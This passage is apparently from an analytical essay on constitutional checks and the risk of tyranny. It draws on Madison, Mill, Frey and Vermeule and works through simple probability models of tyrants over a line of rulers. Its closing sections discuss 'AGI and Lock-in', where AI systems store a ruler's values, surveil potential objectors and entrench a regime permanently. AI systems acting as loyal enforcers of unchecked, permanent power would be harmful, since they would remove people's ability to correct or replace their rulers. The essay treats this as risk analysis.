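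If machines supplied everything the knave wanted, he would have no reason to torture anyone. He might still let people starve, because he cares only about himself. Anyone who predicts atrocities has to assume that the ruler is worse than a knave.

James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, wrote in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Vermeule explains in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that Madison thought elections and written limits alone would not contain a tyrannical legislature. He wanted to give each official a selfish reason to defend his own office, so that a president who loved power would resist a Congress that wanted to take it from him. This arrangement requires at least two ambitious people who can obstruct each other, but it doesn't require anyone to be good.

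### Mill's husbands

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill applied the same reasoning to marriage. Under English law at the time, whatever a wife acquired became her husband's unless a special settlement protected it. The husband had all the legal rights over their children, and cruelty alone would not get her a divorce. Defenders of the law pointed to happy marriages. Mill agreed there were many, and thought "absolute fiends" were as rare as angels. But he argued that laws must be adapted "not to good men, but to bad", since no man had to prove he was fit for such power before he married.

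The husbands Mill described are useful evidence because they were ordinary men who had not overthrown anyone to get their power. Mill thought that affection and interest restrained most of them, but that many men who behaved respectably towards their equals were violent at home, where nobody could resist them. Handgraaf and colleagues found that people can feel responsible for someone who depends on them entirely. Mill denied that dependence had this effect on brutal husbands, who he said concluded that the law had given them their wives as things to use. But Mill offers no figures, and he was campaigning to change the law.

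Giving one ruler total power carries a different kind of risk from giving it to every husband. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of men would abuse anyone in their power. In a country with five million marriages, a law that gives husbands total power will produce about 100,000 victims. If one man has the same power over five million people, the expected number of victims is still 100,000, but there is a 98 percent chance of none and a 2 percent chance of five million. Mill could therefore be certain that his law would protect somebody, while people who guard against a single tyrant may accept the burden of protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

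### Why the average ruler is a bad guide

According to *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), economists usually give two reasons for strict constitutions. One is that people really are knaves unless something stops them. The other is that worse people do disproportionately more harm, so a constitution has to deal with the worst people even if they are rare.

To illustrate the second reason, give each ruler a score for badness and suppose that the harm he does is the square of his score. Nine rulers out of ten score 1, and the tenth scores 10. The average score is 1.9, and a ruler with that score would do 3.6 units of harm. But the average harm is 10.9 units, and the worst ruler does 92 percent of the total. Anyone who planned for a ruler of average badness would underestimate the average harm by a factor of about three.

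So a designer can plan for bad rulers without believing that most rulers are bad. But if she assumed that every ruler would do 100 units of harm, as the worst one does, she would overestimate the danger by a factor of nine.

### Can rules for knaves create knaves?

Frey (1997) objects in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that distrustful laws can destroy people's goodwill towards the state, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Frey, Stutzer and Benz give two explanations for it. A person who has to do something no longer needs her own reasons for doing it, and she may feel insulted that nobody believed she had any. For example, asylum patients who had been paid to make their beds became less willing to do it for nothing.

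The economist Samuel Bowles takes up the same problem in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, where he asks whether incentives that appeal to self-interest weaken the ethical motives that markets and other institutions depend on. The best-known example is in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

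The evidence about constitutions comes from Frey and colleagues, who compared tax evasion across Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income people hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after allowing for differences in tax rates, fines and incomes. In cantons where elected representatives made most decisions, the share was 4 points above average. The size of the fines and the chance of an audit had no clear effect.

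Cantons with honest citizens may have been more willing to let them vote on laws. But even if direct democracy makes people honest, referendums and initiatives let voters overrule their politicians. The Swiss result therefore supports trusting citizens, not rulers. Frey wants a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust.

Crowding out would also have to be very strong to make effective checks harmful. Suppose that 10 percent of rulers would abuse their power if nothing stopped them. Suppose also that checks block nine out of ten attempts, but some decent rulers feel so insulted by them that 30 percent of all rulers now try. The share who succeed still falls from 10 percent to 3. Weak checks are less safe, because those that block only half of attempts do harm once more than 20 percent of rulers try.

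Crowding out could also make the loss of constraints more dangerous. A president who has spent his career under strict rules may have stopped asking what is right and started asking what his lawyers will allow. If AI then freed him from the rules, his conscience might not recover, just as the Haifa parents didn't become punctual again when the fine ended.

### The cost of guarding against a tyrant

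Vermeule, a law professor, attacks constitutional design obsessed with the worst case. According to Harvard Law School's summary of his book, such designers assume that officials who could abuse a power certainly will. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule finds this attitude among the original opponents of the United States Constitution. Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote in his biography of George Washington that these opponents treated the possibility of abuse as "a conclusive argument" against granting a power.

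Some of these opponents wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime, because a government could use one to crush its own people. Alexander Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite invasion, which would threaten its liberty too. He also thought governments would ignore the ban whenever they were frightened, since Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already raised troops to deal with insurrections. Even Madison accepted, in *Federalist* 41, that any power to do good can also do harm. Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of abuse is greater than zero.

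Vermeule also argues that people can often wait and deal with an abuse after it happens. That is reasonable for a minister who might overspend, but nobody could correct an unconstrained ruler afterwards. When Vermeule gives the strongest case for precautions, he includes the danger that some abuses will remove the means of correcting them.

The other drawbacks remain. 80,000 Hours points out that government oversight of AI companies could stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to seize it. Publicising the danger could also lead people to seize power because they fear someone else will. Vermeule similarly suggests that limits on presidents might provoke them to abuse their power, though he calls this a remote possibility. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his book, is highly sceptical of his approach.

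Precautions against other disasters can also help a tyrant. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of pandemics, climate change and AI will lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian ruler could take over. He estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

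Because precautions have downsides, anyone who says that the risk is unacceptable needs at least a rough idea of what share of unconstrained rulers would be tyrants. Suppose that sharing the best AI widely lowers the chance that anyone gains unchecked power by 2 percentage points, but raises the chance of a disaster as bad as tyranny, such as an engineered plague, by half a point. If 90 percent of unconstrained rulers would be tyrants, the policy lowers the risk of tyranny by 1.8 points and is well worth having. If only 10 percent would be, it lowers that risk by 0.2 points and does more harm than good.

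The answer changes again for someone who thinks a kind but unchecked ruler is a fifth as bad to live under as a tyrant. At 10 percent, the policy also prevents 1.8 points of kind but unchecked rule, which she counts as 0.36 points of tyranny. The total benefit is then 0.56 points, which makes the policy barely worth having.

### A line of rulers

A small risk from each ruler can become a large one over many reigns. As an illustration, suppose that each ruler has a 10 percent chance of being a tyrant, regardless of what the others were like. The chance that at least one of ten rulers is a tyrant is

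$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

and it approaches certainty as the line gets longer.

The chance of at least one tyrant is lower if the rulers resemble one another. Suppose the ruling family is equally likely to raise its children well, in which case none becomes a tyrant, or badly, in which case each has a 20 percent chance of becoming one. Any given ruler still has a 10 percent chance of being a tyrant, but the chance of at least one tyrant among ten rulers falls to about 45 percent.

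A ruler might also end the line by giving power back to the people for good. Let $q$ be the chance that a given ruler is a tyrant and $h$ the chance that he gives power back. Otherwise he rules decently and passes his power to an heir, who faces the same odds. The chance $T$ that tyranny comes first satisfies

$$T = q + (1-q-h)\,T \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{q}{q+h}$$

If $q$ and $h$ are both 10 percent, $T$ is 50 percent. If $h$ is 30 percent instead, $T$ is 25 percent, however long the line of rulers could have been. Tyranny is certain to come eventually only if $h$ is zero. So anyone who expects a tyrant sooner or later is also assuming that rulers hardly ever give up their power permanently.

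Absolute power is hard to give up permanently. Sulla resigned as dictator and left Rome a constitution meant to prevent anyone from seizing power as he had, but 35 years later Caesar was dictator for life.

A tyrant in the line of rulers doesn't make tyranny last either, because he eventually dies. With the same 10 percent chance for each ruler, about a tenth of all reigns would be tyrannical, and most tyrants would be followed by a better ruler. The original conclusion follows only if a tyrant can stop his successors from being different.

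### When the first ruler can fix the future

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person could make this possible. A ruler could store his values in such a system, which could apply them to cases he never thought of. Error-correcting software and many copies in different places would keep the values intact. Loyal machines would act on them, and there could be enough of these machines to watch everyone who might object. If the regime had no military or economic rival to begin with, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

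Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would want it. It also requires developers to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, which they don't yet know how to do. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the system's values would stay fixed as it learned about the world. One remedy is for the system to check difficult decisions with a fresh copy of its original self. A more extreme one is to halt philosophy, and even technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas.

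Longer lives alone would not let rulers lock in the future. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if people didn't age. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, so a ruler would also need machines to prevent coups and revolts.

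Suppose that rulers can do all this, and that each still has a 10 percent chance of being a tyrant:

| Who fixes the future | Chance of tyranny over ten reigns | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 65% that it happens at least once | Until a better ruler takes over |
| The first ruler, whatever he is like | 10% | Permanently |
| The first tyrant, because decent rulers fix nothing | 65% | Permanently |

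If the first ruler locks in the future, tyranny is much less likely to occur than in a line of ten rulers who can't. On average, people spend a tenth of the time under tyranny in either case, but without lock-in that time is spread over many reigns. With lock-in, everything depends on the first ruler's motives, so it matters enormously how he is selected. A decent ruler can protect people from every later tyrant, including his own descendants, but if he is cruel, no better heir will ever replace him.

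In the worst case, only tyrants make permanent choices about the future. This is quite plausible, because a decent ruler may doubt his own judgement and leave the future open, while a fanatic has no such doubts. If a decent ruler avoids permanent commitments, as Herd expects, and later hands power to an heir, that heir could be a fanatic.

A decent ruler could avoid this without imposing his own opinions forever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that institutions could be stable while still allowing change from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. A ruler who set up machines to enforce that arrangement, and gave himself no way to override them, would have given power back for good, whereas Sulla could only write laws and hope that the next general would obey them.
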